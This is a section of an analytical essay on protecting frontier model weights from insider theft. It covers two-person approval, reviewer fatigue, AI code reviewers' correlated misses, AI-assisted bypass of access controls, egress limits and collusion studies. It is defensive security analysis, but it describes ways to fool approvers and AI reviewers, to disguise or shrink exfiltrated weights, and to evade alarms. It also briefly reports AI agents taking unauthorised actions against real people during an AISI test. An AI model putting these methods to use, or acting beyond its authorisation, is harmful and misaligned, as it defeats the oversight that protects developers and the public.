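Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 developers to review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays. Most had at least three years' professional experience, and nobody told them the experiment was about security. Eighty received a version with an SQL injection flaw, a well-known weakness that lets an attacker run database commands by typing them into an input field. The other 66 received a version that didn't check for negative numbers, so an employee could gain by entering one. Both flaws come from failing to check input, but 65 per cent of the first group found the SQL injection, while only 21 per cent of the second found the unchecked number.

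The researchers then warned everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what it was, and let those who had missed it look again. This time, 13 of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection found it, compared with 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked number. An engineer trying to hide a way of copying weights would presumably avoid anything resembling a textbook example, so the lower figures, for the unchecked number, are more relevant.

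*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested whether instructions help code reviewers find security flaws. Reviewers read 160 lines of code that wrote users' passwords to an error log and protected stored passwords with MD5, a method that attackers broke long ago. Of 33 reviewers with no special instructions, one found the logged password and seven found MD5. Of 41 asked to look for security problems, 19 found the logged password and 25 found MD5. Adding a checklist brought no significant further gain, even when it had only seven items, all relevant to the code.

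These figures suggest that briefing one reviewer well helps much more than adding a second. If one unprompted reviewer has a 3 per cent chance of noticing the logged password, two working independently have about a 6 per cent chance. A single reviewer who knew to look for security problems had a 46 per cent chance. The one unprompted reviewer who noticed it worked at a bank that sends its staff warnings about sensitive data in logs. Three of those who missed MD5 said that finding it wasn't their responsibility, and one assumed that someone else would do a security assessment. Sagan described similar behaviour among guards at nuclear sites as social shirking.

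The percentages won't carry over to weight requests. The reviewers were volunteers who had never seen the code and had little at stake, and the flaws looked like honest mistakes. A request for weights may be two lines long, which makes it quicker to read than 160 lines of Java but leaves much less to check. The tendency to find the kind of problem one has in mind probably does carry over. An approver who is thinking about whether the engineer's test will work may not ask whether she is stealing the checkpoint.

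### Load and habit

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes they completed. By April 2026 the company was producing about three times as many changes, but the number of people reviewing them had grown by only half, so the load on each reviewer had doubled.

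The company coped mainly by having people review less. The share of changes reviewed by a human fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed by an automated tool rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share of changes on which human reviewers left a written comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but roughly doubled the number they approved without comment.

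Some of those silent approvals may have followed a careful reading. The share of changes that engineers later reversed stayed flat, which He and colleagues took as evidence against a sudden fall in quality. This is weaker evidence about security, because engineers reverse a change when it breaks something, and a line of code that secretly copies a checkpoint to another machine may not break anything.

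Developers elsewhere report the same strain. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company. Since AI-assisted coding arrived, 47 per cent said they more often reviewed code less thoroughly than they wanted to, while 19 per cent said this happened less often. One interviewee said of people submitting code that "they want an approval, they don't want a review." The response rate was about 9 per cent and the answers are impressions, so they are better evidence of how reviewers feel than of what they miss.

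In the same survey, 49 per cent of respondents said that authors were now more often unable to explain or justify their own changes, and 26 per cent said less often. This result matters more for catching a liar. An engineer who couldn't say why a line was there used to attract suspicion. Now she can say that the AI wrote it, and her reviewer has probably heard that often from honest colleagues.

People who approve weight requests should have a lighter load than this. In the earlier example of fixed-length access, fifty engineers each made two requests a week. Twenty approvers would each see five a week, which leaves plenty of time for each request. Bad requests will still be difficult to catch because almost every request the approvers see will be genuine.

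People miss a larger share of what they are looking for simply because it is rare. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search for tools in artificial baggage-scanner images. When half the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools. When only 1 per cent of the images did, they missed 30 per cent. An approver may go years without receiving a malicious request, and so without any reward for checking carefully.

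Whether people approve requests out of habit also depends on how often past warnings were real. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt studied more than 25 million browser warnings in 2013. They found that people clicked through about 70 per cent of Chrome's warnings about a website's security certificate, a type of warning that is often a false alarm. Firefox users clicked through fewer than 10 per cent of warnings about malicious software. Reflexive approval is therefore not inevitable, but people will tend towards it when the requests they see are nearly always harmless.

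Login prompts are the closest everyday equivalent of an approval button. Microsoft reported in 2022 that about 1 per cent of users accept an unexpected prompt the first time they see one. At that rate, an attacker who tries a hundred different people has a 63 per cent chance that at least one accepts. Attackers can also prompt the same person repeatedly. In September 2022, an attacker with an Uber contractor's stolen password kept triggering login prompts until the contractor accepted one. A requester who can pick her approver, and try another after a refusal, has some of the same advantage. Limiting retries and showing each approver any earlier refusals would remove most of that advantage.

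### Three signatures on one false screen

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, kept much of its customers' money in a wallet that could pay out only after several people had signed. On 21 February 2025, three signers approved what looked like a routine transfer to the exchange's everyday wallet. Chief executive Ben Zhou signed last. The instruction they signed replaced the program controlling the first wallet, and attackers then emptied that wallet of about $1.5 billion, a theft the FBI blamed on North Korea.

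The thieves had broken into the computer of a developer at Safe, which supplied the web page where Bybit's staff prepared and read their transactions. They altered the page to display the routine transfer while passing a different instruction to the signers' hardware devices. The devices showed some data about the real instruction, but in a form few people could interpret. The thieves hadn't stolen anyone's key or bribed anyone.

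A fourth or tenth signer would have made little difference, since they would all have read the same page. A company that guards model weights has the same weakness if its approvers rely on one web page to see what they are approving. Someone who could alter that page could make an export of the weights look like a diagnostic test.

The comparison is too pessimistic in one respect. The thieves controlled the wallet as soon as the last signature arrived, whereas an approval for weight access usually only allows copying to begin. An egress limit slows the copying, so a security team may still have time to stop it. If the limit is missing or too high, the two cases are much more alike.

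### A call full of colleagues

In January 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a confidential transaction, supposedly from the company's chief financial officer. The employee suspected fraud but was reassured by a video call with fakes of the financial officer and other people the employee recognised, which the fraudsters had made from public recordings. The employee made 15 transfers totalling about HK$200 million (US$25 million) and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office.

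In the Arup fraud, a doubtful employee looked to colleagues on a call for confirmation, but the fraudsters were impersonating those colleagues. A genuine second signature would have required the fraudsters to fool another person, and it would have helped most if that person had not been on the call. If the second signer had relied on the employee's word that the chief financial officer had confirmed everything, both signatures would still have rested on one deception.

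A deepfake isn't enough to submit a request for model weights at a company that requires a physical security key and an approved laptop, but it could still influence the approver. For example, an engineer could make the request under her own name, and the approver could then get a phone call in a faked version of her manager's voice saying the matter is urgent. The call doesn't pass through the enforcement system, so the system can't record or check it.

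Impersonating someone by phone has become easy. Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid reported in 2025 that listeners judged a cloned voice and the real one to be the same person about 80 per cent of the time, and recognised a clone as artificial only about 60 per cent of the time. Written deception has become easier too. In 2024 Fredrik Heiding and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers. Of those who received a message that an AI system had researched and written by itself, 54 per cent clicked the link, the same share as for messages written by human experts. Only 12 per cent of those who received a generic phishing email clicked.

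AI can also argue persuasively. In an experiment with 900 people, published by Francesco Salvi and colleagues in 2025, participants debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had a few personal details about its opponent, it was more persuasive in 64 per cent of the debates where one side did better. The models in these experiments are now far out of date, so the figures probably understate the problem.

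Clicking a link or shifting an opinion is a smaller step than granting access to a company's most valuable file. The approver can also ask questions, and he knows the log will record his name. But an insider already knows her colleagues, an advantage the AI in these experiments lacked.

### Giving the approver something to check

Bybit's experience suggests that approvers should have a display that neither the requester nor the people who run the approval page can alter. The approver's device would receive the instruction directly from the enforcement system and show in plain words which checkpoint is involved, what operation would be performed, where the output would go and for how long. A hardened phone like the one Google gives its requesters could serve approvers too. The display is only useful if the request is for one specific operation rather than an open session.

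If engineers automate the most common harmless requests, approvers can give the rest more attention. Approvers should also see a different screen for an export than for a routine test. In a 2015 study, Bonnie Anderson and colleagues scanned people's brains while showing them security warnings. The visual response fell sharply after the second viewing of the same warning, but less so when the warning's appearance kept changing. Braz and colleagues found a large benefit from telling reviewers to think about security, but they measured it once, on people who had just read the instruction. The same habituation would probably shrink that benefit with repetition.

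An approver who gets a phone call from someone claiming to be a manager can hang up and call the manager's number in the company directory to check. Arup's employee discovered the fraud there by making a similar check, but only after the money had gone. The company has to make it normal for a junior engineer to call back a vice-president this way, or people will skip the check when someone is impersonating one.

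An approver from the requesting engineer's own team knows whether the fault she wants to investigate exists, but may share her deadline, manager and assumptions. An approver from another team can refuse more easily, but may have to take her word for the technical case. Nuclear two-person rules require a second person who can recognise a wrong act. For routine access, a teammate is probably the better choice. For the few requests that would move weights out of their protected environment, a company could require both approvers and have the outsider check evidence that the requester didn't write, such as an automatic error report or a ticket from another department.

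A company can also send its approvers invented bad requests to keep them alert, as airports do with baggage screeners by projecting false images of weapons into their scanners. Approvers would then see bad requests more often, and the company could measure how many they catch. A reliable estimate would take many tests. If approvers caught 18 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 97 per cent.

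### Whether an AI reviewer is a second party

An AI reviewer doesn't get tired, and it can read every line of a change that a person would skim. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, according to WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Says Claude Now Writes 80% of Its Production Code* (2026), and Claude also reviews nearly all of it. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of changes with substantive review comments rose from 16 to 54 per cent once the company began using the tool. Engineers marked fewer than 1 per cent of its findings as incorrect, according to InfoQ (2026).

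Those figures describe what the tool flagged, not how much it missed. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, measured misses directly by giving three Claude 5.5 models 90 AI-written changes to Django, a widely used web framework. All 90 had passed the project's ordinary tests, but 55 were wrong by stricter criteria. The strongest model, Opus 5.5, accepted 25 of the 55 at high effort, and no other setting did better. It rejected only 2 of the 35 correct changes.

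The true miss rate may be lower, because for 32 of the 55 the original task may not have required what the stricter test checked. Those faults were also accidental, whereas a thief would design hers to look right. Shen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which an AI judge was 55.4 per cent accurate at classifying deliberately deceptive security fixes. Guessing between two equally common answers would be 50 per cent accurate.

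At low effort, the models sometimes skipped their written reasoning and, like a tired human reviewer, approved every change they reviewed that way. When the researchers repeated 20 of Opus's high-effort reviews, all 20 verdicts stayed the same. The sample is small, but it suggests that running the same model again does not provide an independent check. It also means that an engineer with access to the reviewing model could privately test versions of a harmful change until one passed, and expect it to pass again.

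As with pairs of nuclear workers, how much a second reviewer adds depends on whether both miss the same things. Suppose each of two reviewers misses a fraction *p* of bad changes, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.25 between the errors of different models judging the same claims. At that correlation, two reviewers who each miss one in ten bad requests would both miss about one in thirty, compared with one in a hundred if their errors were independent. For two copies of one model, the correlation may be close to 1, in which case the second copy would catch almost nothing that the first missed.

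*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more similar errors when they come from the same developer or are more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable. If this trend continues, AI reviewers will miss fewer bad requests as they improve, but different reviewers will increasingly miss the same ones.

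Human reviewers differ from one another much more than AI reviewers do. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared reviews of scientific papers and found that two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same passage 20.9 per cent of the time, compared with 3.4 per cent for two humans and 5.1 per cent for a human and an AI. Reviewing a paper isn't the same as approving access, but the result is a reason to pair an AI with a person rather than with another AI.

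Using a different developer's model helps less reliably than the theory suggests. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs and documents. Two reviews by the model that had written the programs and documents found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another developer's found 56.7 per cent. The mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 alone, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from combining two. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Claude's review improved programs that GPT-5.5 had drafted, but GPT-5.5's review made Claude's drafts worse.

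An AI reviewer therefore shouldn't count as the second party for access to weights, especially when the same model wrote the request or the code. Anthropic applies this rule to ordinary changes, and says its review tool won't approve them because "that's still a human call." Anthropic's use of Claude to help re-check small updates to approved changes is a less certain case, because an engineer could save the harmful line for an update.

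Keeping a human approver doesn't fully solve the problem if he relies on the same model as the engineer. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 79 per cent of those who described how they used AI in reviews said it helped them to understand a change or guided their attention. Suppose our engineer has Claude write her change and the justification for it, and her approver has Claude summarise both. The log will show two people, but if Claude overlooks the line that copies the weights, or is misled by a comment the engineer wrote in the code, both may be relying on one mistake, much as Bybit's signers relied on one page.

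The approver can reduce this risk by reading the actual instruction and forming a view before he opens the summary. It also helps to give the AI something to check the request against. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI reviewer given only the code can only check the code against itself. For weights, the company could supply the error logs, the ticket's history and a list of what the requested tool is allowed to do, and have the AI point out contradictions for the approver to judge. If there were a hundred genuine requests a week, the AI would wrongly object to about six of them at the false-alarm rate that Shen and colleagues measured, and a few approvers could look into those. If there were many more false alarms, the approvers might start to ignore the AI, as a developer interviewed for *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) said happens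 when tools produce too many false positives.

AI developers face a tradeoff if they also want the AI reviewer to be independent. Anthropic could have a rival's model check the code that guards Claude's weights, but that would mean sending the code to the rival's servers. It could instead run an openly available model on its own machines, which would keep the code private, but the model would probably be a weaker reviewer.

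## One insider with AI help: can the rule be bypassed?

An engineer who can reach the weights without filing a request doesn't have to fool an approver. She only has to find a mistake in the company's systems, and AI models have become very good at finding mistakes. The argument that this undermines the two-person rule has four premises:

1. The rule binds people only where the enforcement system controls access.
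2. Every enforcement system has flaws, or leaves some route to the weights uncovered.
3. Finding those flaws and routes used to take rare skill.
4. AI now supplies that skill.

If all four are true, one insider may no longer need a second insider. But that conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that the engineer, after finding a way around the approval system, can use it without anyone stopping her and then get an enormous file out of the company.

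### Where the rule doesn't reach

Almost by definition, the rule binds only where the enforcement system controls access. An approval service can't block a read that never passes through it, such as when a storage administrator restores a backup. Encrypting stored checkpoints leaves fewer such routes, but the engineer can still attack the key service or a machine that decrypts the weights. Training and research also still produce readable checkpoints.

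A system can have gaps in many places, though nobody can prove that every system has one. The approval service might have a software flaw, such as accepting an approval that has expired. Sound software might be misconfigured, so that a folder meant for five people is open to five hundred. The engineer might still have a privilege from a project that ended last year, or a colleague might have forgotten a copy of the checkpoint on a test machine. Suppose a company has 200 places where a mistake would open a way around the rule, and a 99 per cent chance of getting each one right. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all 200 are right is about 13 per cent.

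The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a gap like this in its own research platform. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which staff had AI models attack a staging copy of the platform, which had the same defences as the real one but no real data. The models started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach information that a researcher shouldn't be able to read. One model found a misconfiguration that let it reach other users' data, using less than £150 worth of computing. The attack required five steps in sequence. AISI's engineers could follow it once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

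Of the published tests, this exercise comes closest to an insider with AI help, because the agent began with legitimate access. It shows that an organisation with its own security specialists can overlook a route that a model finds with few resources. The same search might not reach a leading developer's weights, which should be behind more barriers than researchers' files.

### Who could find a route before

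Most employees lack the skill to find a bypass on their own, but someone who built the storage system or maintains the approval service may already know one. AI adds little for them. It helps more if the insider is a researcher who works with checkpoints every day but has never attacked a network. If fifty people can request access and four could find a bypass unaided, AI might raise that number to nearly fifty.

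Professional attackers also relied on their own skill until recently. In May 2026, Google reported the first known case of attackers using AI to develop a zero-day exploit, a working attack on a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about (Rowe 2026, *Google Reports a First*).

The nuclear weapons rule that bars people with Sigma 14 access from two-person teams works only while knowledge of bypasses stays in classified documents. Engineers at an AI company need to read much of the code and many of the settings to do their jobs, and a capable model may be able to work out a bypass from the same material. The company would then have no list of the people who know a bypass.

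An AI developer could partly separate access to the weights from knowledge of the system that enforces the two-person rule. It could bar people who can request weights from reading that system's code and settings, and bar the people who maintain the system from requesting weights. An insider could then either request weights or have an AI model search the code and settings for a way around the rule, but not both, unless she found a way to get both kinds of access.

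The company can also record what employees ask its own AI tools, and may notice someone trying to learn how to bypass the rule. If the engineer uses an outside model instead, she first has to give it internal code, which the company can monitor for. However, such records can have gaps, as Anthropic's do.

### What the models can do

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By December, two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, a much harder simulation, in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI had not planted a route for the models to find.

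Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, described Zero Energy, which imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate network domains for its offices, administrators and researchers. The models began with a connection to the network but no login, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems. They ran experiments on the defences and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

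Several conditions made Zero Energy easier than a real theft. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and some of Windows' protections for stored passwords. Automated software defended the machines, but there was no security team, human or AI, to respond. A mistake in the network's router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Administrative control also might not be enough to steal weights from a company that decrypts them only inside an enclave.

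Other conditions made the simulation harder. Our engineer starts with a valid login, an approved laptop and a good idea of where the checkpoints are. Her company probably also has old accounts and half-retired software, which the simulation lacked. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, though it noted that human guidance could improve the results. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, found that each tenfold increase in computing improved results by a similar amount, with no sign of levelling off.

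Irregular, the security company formerly called Pattern Labs, tests models on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 63 per cent of easy challenges, 30 per cent of medium ones and 39 per cent of hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14 to 17 per cent in each group. Neither model solved any of the hardest challenges, which Irregular calls Elite, so the best-defended targets may still be out of reach.

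GPT-6 Astra also solved 20 of 22 shorter exercises at least once, including some on evading detection. This standard is generous because it ignores failed attempts, and an insider whose first attempt sets off an alarm may not get a second.

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI similarly said it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model can reach that threshold by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal.

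The public version has safeguards that AISI's test left out. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around those safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests for disallowed hacking help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This would hinder an insider, since an intrusion takes many requests and any refusal could delay her. But some of the most useful requests look innocent. A conscientious engineer might well ask a model to check her company's access settings for mistakes. An AI company's employee may also be able to use an internal model with fewer safeguards.

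Attackers are using these abilities outside tests too. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported in November that attackers were increasingly moving from simple prompts to autonomous frameworks of several AI agents working together. Arghire's *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (2026) reported that both state-backed groups and criminals were adopting AI, and that one framework had turned software flaws into working attacks by itself. However, attackers with many possible victims can look for weak ones, while our engineer has to get past one particular company's defences.

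The flaws she needs are often logic bugs, in which software breaks the unstated rules it should follow. An approval service that lets people approve their own requests can run without crashing, so a tool that looks for crashes won't find the bug. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using language models to find such bugs, and the simplest worked best. An elaborate set-up may therefore be unnecessary, both for an insider and for a company searching its own code.

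Together, these results make it likely that AI can supply the skill needed to find a bypass in many company networks. They are weaker evidence that a theft would succeed, because none of the tests had an employee use a model while a security team tried to catch her.

### Searching before the insider does

A company can use the same models to search its own systems before an insider does. It can search openly, with full access, and fix what it finds, while an insider has to hide her search and may see only part of the system. AISI fixed the route its agents found, and its project used less than £1,000 worth of computing. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's Claude Code, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to analyse another of the company's software tools and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts, according to *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026).

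Automated attackers can also work faster than outside experts. Anthropic compared its own automated system with people who had tried to defeat its safeguards on biological weapons in a competition for rewards. The system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons, and it took one or two days, while the competition had taken weeks or months. However, the test involved getting forbidden answers from a model, not breaking into a network.

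The company's task is harder in one respect, because it must close every route that matters and the insider needs only one. It also has to work out which reported flaws are real. When AISI had models read its source code, they produced more reports of serious flaws than the other methods did, but many of the flaws turned out to be minor or impossible to exploit. This method was the easiest to start but needed the most human work, because AISI's most experienced engineers had to sort the reports.

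New code can create a new way to bypass the two-person rule, so the company should search each change for bypasses before deploying it. It should use more than one model for the search, because AISI found that different models had different strengths.

A successful search produces a list of working bypasses, which a thief would want. An AI company could be less strict with people who have seen the list than the U.S. Air Force is with readers of its bypass studies. Until engineers have fixed a flaw, the company could bar its searchers from requesting weights and withhold the finding from people who can request them. A software fix may take a day, so these restrictions needn't last for the rest of anyone's career.

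### What a proof can rule out

Formal verification can show that a program has no flaws of a particular kind, which searching for flaws can't do. Engineers first write a specification, a precise statement of what the program must always or never do. They or an AI model then write a mathematical proof that the code meets the specification for every input the specification covers, whereas a test tries only some inputs. A separate program checks each step of the proof.

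Formal proofs about software used to take experts years, so they were impractical for most programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the verification company Theorem. Anthropic argued that standard defences no longer suffice because AI can easily find and exploit bugs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 specified entry points, for inputs under 64 megabytes on a modelled processor and operating system. Within those limits, the programs can't crash or misuse memory.

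Ruling out memory errors is valuable because attackers have long used them to break into computers, but an approval service without them could still let the engineer approve her own request.

Google DeepMind has proved properties closer to what an approval system needs. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified the software behind the Signal messaging protocol, proving among other things that it authenticates users and keeps their connections secret. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which a checker verified. People still have to trust about 26,000 lines that specify what the software should do and how the processor behaves.

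A developer could specify that its key service never releases a key unless two different authorised people have approved the same request within the past hour. Proving that the service meets this specification would rule out every bug in it that breaks the rule. The proof wouldn't establish that two accounts belong to two people, since a program can't determine that from its inputs. As Tolmach and Klaus point out, a proof covers only its own model of the system and its specification, and getting those right becomes the hard part as proofs get easier to produce. They work for a company that sells verification, but here they are describing its limits.

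The software beneath a verified program can also have flaws. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) reports a memory error found by feeding unusual inputs to a verified version of zlib, a compression library. The error was in the runtime, the supporting software that the program needs to run.

Proofs therefore suit small, important pieces of software, such as the key service and the loader that handles decrypted weights. A company that has to trust less software can feasibly prove more of it correct. A proof of the key service won't remove an old privilege or find a forgotten copy of the weights. Anyone who could rewrite the specification alone could also weaken the guarantee, so changes to the specification need a second person too.

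### Watching for attempts

In AISI's exercise on its own platform, a basic commercial alarm system flagged none of the agent's activity. A more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to take on other identities' credentials and unexpected network traffic. AISI reported which alarms went off, but not whether its staff could have stopped a real thief in time.

The engineer can do part of her search without setting off alarms by asking a model to read code she is allowed to see. But if many of the model's leads are false, as AISI's were, she has to test them on the live system, where she may set off an alarm. Suppose one lead in ten is real and each attempt has a one in ten chance of setting off an alarm. She then has about a 47 per cent chance of finding a working route before an alarm sounds. If half the leads are real, her chance rises to 82 per cent. Better models will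 help her by giving her fewer false leads, unless the company's alarms also improve.

Alarms on outbound data can catch a transfer of weights after someone bypasses the rule. On 28 July 2026, staff at AISI noticed unusual transfers leaving its research systems during a test of AI agents, and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. In 10 of the test's 122 runs, agents had taken unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. A one-hour response would be fast enough to interrupt most thefts of weights if the company discovers the transfer early and the copying takes much longer than an hour.

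### How long a copy takes

An egress limit is meant to make the copying take that long. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced "preliminary" limits and expected eventually to set them low enough to make undetected theft very difficult, even for an attacker who had "otherwise significantly compromised our systems." The limit still works after the engineer has bypassed the approval system and can read the weights, so it addresses the copying step, which is missing from the bypass argument.

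The time in seconds needed to copy a model is

$$t = \frac{N \times b}{8r}$$

where *N* is the number of parameters (individual weights), *b* is the number of bits used to store each one, and *r* is the limit in bytes per second. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte, or eight bits, each takes up one terabyte. At one megabyte per second, it takes about 11.6 days to copy.

| What the thief copies | Size | At 1 MB per second | At 100 kB per second |
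|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters, 8 bits each | 1 TB | 11.6 days | 116 days |
| The same model, rounded to 4 bits | 500 GB | 5.8 days | 58 days |
| The same model, rounded to 2 bits | 250 GB | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| 100 billion parameters, 4 bits each | 50 GB | 14 hours | 5.8 days |

Ordinary file compression saves relatively little because weights have few repeated patterns. Rounding them to fewer bits saves much more. Models often work nearly as well at four bits per parameter, but usually lose more of their ability at two. The engineer would have to do the rounding inside the protected environment before sending anything, which would give the company another chance to notice her. Smaller models are easier to steal because they have fewer parameters to send, so a limit that protects a company's largest model may do little for a smaller one.

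The company can set its limit on outbound traffic based on how long it needs to catch a thief. If the smallest copy worth stealing is 250 gigabytes and the security team might take 30 days to notice and stop the transfer, the limit has to be about 96 kilobytes per second. The limit has to apply to all outbound traffic combined, because ten connections at that speed could send out the whole copy in three days.

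Legitimate traffic makes such a low limit hard to achieve. A token, the unit of text that a language model produces, averages about four bytes. A service that sends customers a million tokens per second therefore sends four megabytes per second, enough to transfer the one-terabyte model in 2.9 days. If the engineer could disguise pieces of the checkpoint as the model's answers, a limit on total traffic wouldn't stop her. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether outputs came from a specific set of weights, which could help expose this. It has also begun signing all its internal token traffic, and the signatures have revealed one harmless fault.

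Moving checkpoints between data centres is even harder under a low bandwidth limit. Copying one terabyte a day takes about 11.6 megabytes per second, and a thief who could use that link could also copy a terabyte in a day. In their SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping each enclave that holds weights within a single building and using encrypted drives to move anything too large for its slow outbound link. They acknowledge that this might make training one model across distant sites infeasible.

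They also call for a physical limit on the link, intended to hold even when other defences fail. An administrator who had bypassed the approval system might be able to raise a limit set only in software.

Limits on network traffic don't stop someone from carrying the weights out of the building on a drive. A drive that writes one gigabyte per second can copy one terabyte of weights in about 17 minutes. The company therefore has to keep any weights on removable drives encrypted and control who can connect a device to a machine that decrypts them. Two-person integrity helps because a colleague in the room can see someone plugging in a drive. A strict egress limit may force a lone insider to try copying the weights to a drive, where a second person can catch her.

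### Isolated networks

The SL5 draft would go further than a slow link by moving training, research and internal use of the best models onto an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet or the company's ordinary systems. An engineer who bypassed the approval system there could read the weights but couldn't send them to an outside computer. But staff would also lose direct access to online tools, and all data from outside would have to be screened in a separate area first.

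Anthropic has been testing whether it could work this way, but it postponed the first phase from May to September 2026 so that staff could work on broader security improvements. Based on early discussions, it doubted in May whether isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, and it thought powerful AI might arrive in that time.

By October the company had prototyped its main workflows under extreme security practices, mostly to measure how much those practices would slow people down. It had also listed the controls it needed and begun implementing them.

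The isolated environments Anthropic plans to use soon are for inference, which is probably the easiest work to isolate because a finished model only has to receive prompts and return answers. If those answers go to customers, the connection still needs an egress limit. Researchers, by contrast, constantly need new code and data, and they are the people most likely to work with readable checkpoints. Anthropic hasn't set a public date for isolating their work, and it said it had put off building physical controls as strong as the rest of the prototype. Without those controls, an insider could still carry the weights out of an isolated network on a drive.

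## Two colluding insiders who both have AI help

An engineer who recruits her approver satisfies the two-person rule, so the enforcement system gives her access to the checkpoint. The rule therefore works only if two authorised people rarely want to steal something together.

### Finding an accomplice and trusting him

Such pairs are hard to form. The engineer can't be sure a colleague is willing until she asks, and if she asks the wrong one, he may report her before she has taken anything. If a colleague does agree, each of them has to rely on someone who is willing to betray their employer. The sociologist Diego Gambetta called this the villain's paradox, because the people most willing to join a crime may also be the most likely to cheat their partners.

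Andrighetto, Angelovski and colleagues (2024), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in the Villain's Dilemma*, turned the paradox into a game for 378 students in Rome. In each of 30 rounds, a student could stay out and earn 2 units, or join and work with a partner from the same group of six. The first partner rolled a die in private and reported a number. If the second partner reported the same number, each earned that many units. If the second reported one less, the second took both amounts and the first got nothing. A pair earned the most by both reporting six, which gave them 6 units each, but the second partner could take 11 by answering a six with a five.

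Students betrayed their partners in 31 to 39 per cent of interactions, depending on what they knew about one another. When they could see what everyone in their group had reported in the previous round, 39 per cent of interactions ended in two sixes, compared with 9 to 12 per cent when they saw only their current partner's last report. Students who had reported higher rolls when playing alone were more likely to betray a partner, as Gambetta's paradox predicts. Despite the risk of betrayal, students chose to join at least four times out of five. The game differs from a company, where an insider could go to the police and there is no published record of which employees cheat.

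Colluding insiders who steal model weights have less reason to betray each other over their shares than thieves who steal cash, because each can keep a complete copy. They may still compete to sell the weights first, and either can still confess.

### How readily pairs cheat

People cheat together readily when there is no risk of betrayal. Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, had 20 pairs in Germany play a simpler dice game. One player rolled a die in private and typed in a number. The other saw that number, rolled a second die in private and typed in a number too. If the numbers matched, each player earned that many euros. Otherwise, they earned nothing. Honest pairs would match about 17 per cent of the time. These pairs reported matches 81.5 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for people who rolled and reported both dice alone.

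An accomplice may not need a share of the proceeds. When the second player earned a fixed €1 whatever happened, pairs still reported matches 41.5 per cent of the time. The players also conspired without talking. In one pair, after both players had reported five fours in a row, the first reported another four and the second reported a six, apparently to suggest that they aim higher.

*Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) combined 123 versions of such experiments, with 10,923 participants. On average, groups took about 36 per cent of the extra money that lying could have earned them. They lied less when their lies cost other participants or a charity money, and less in the field than in the laboratory. Partners lied more as they played more rounds together.

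None of these experiments punished lying, and the stakes were small, so we can't use them to estimate how many engineers would risk prison to steal a checkpoint. They are better evidence about favours, such as approving a colleague's request without reading it, which do the approver no immediate harm but may make him easier to recruit later.

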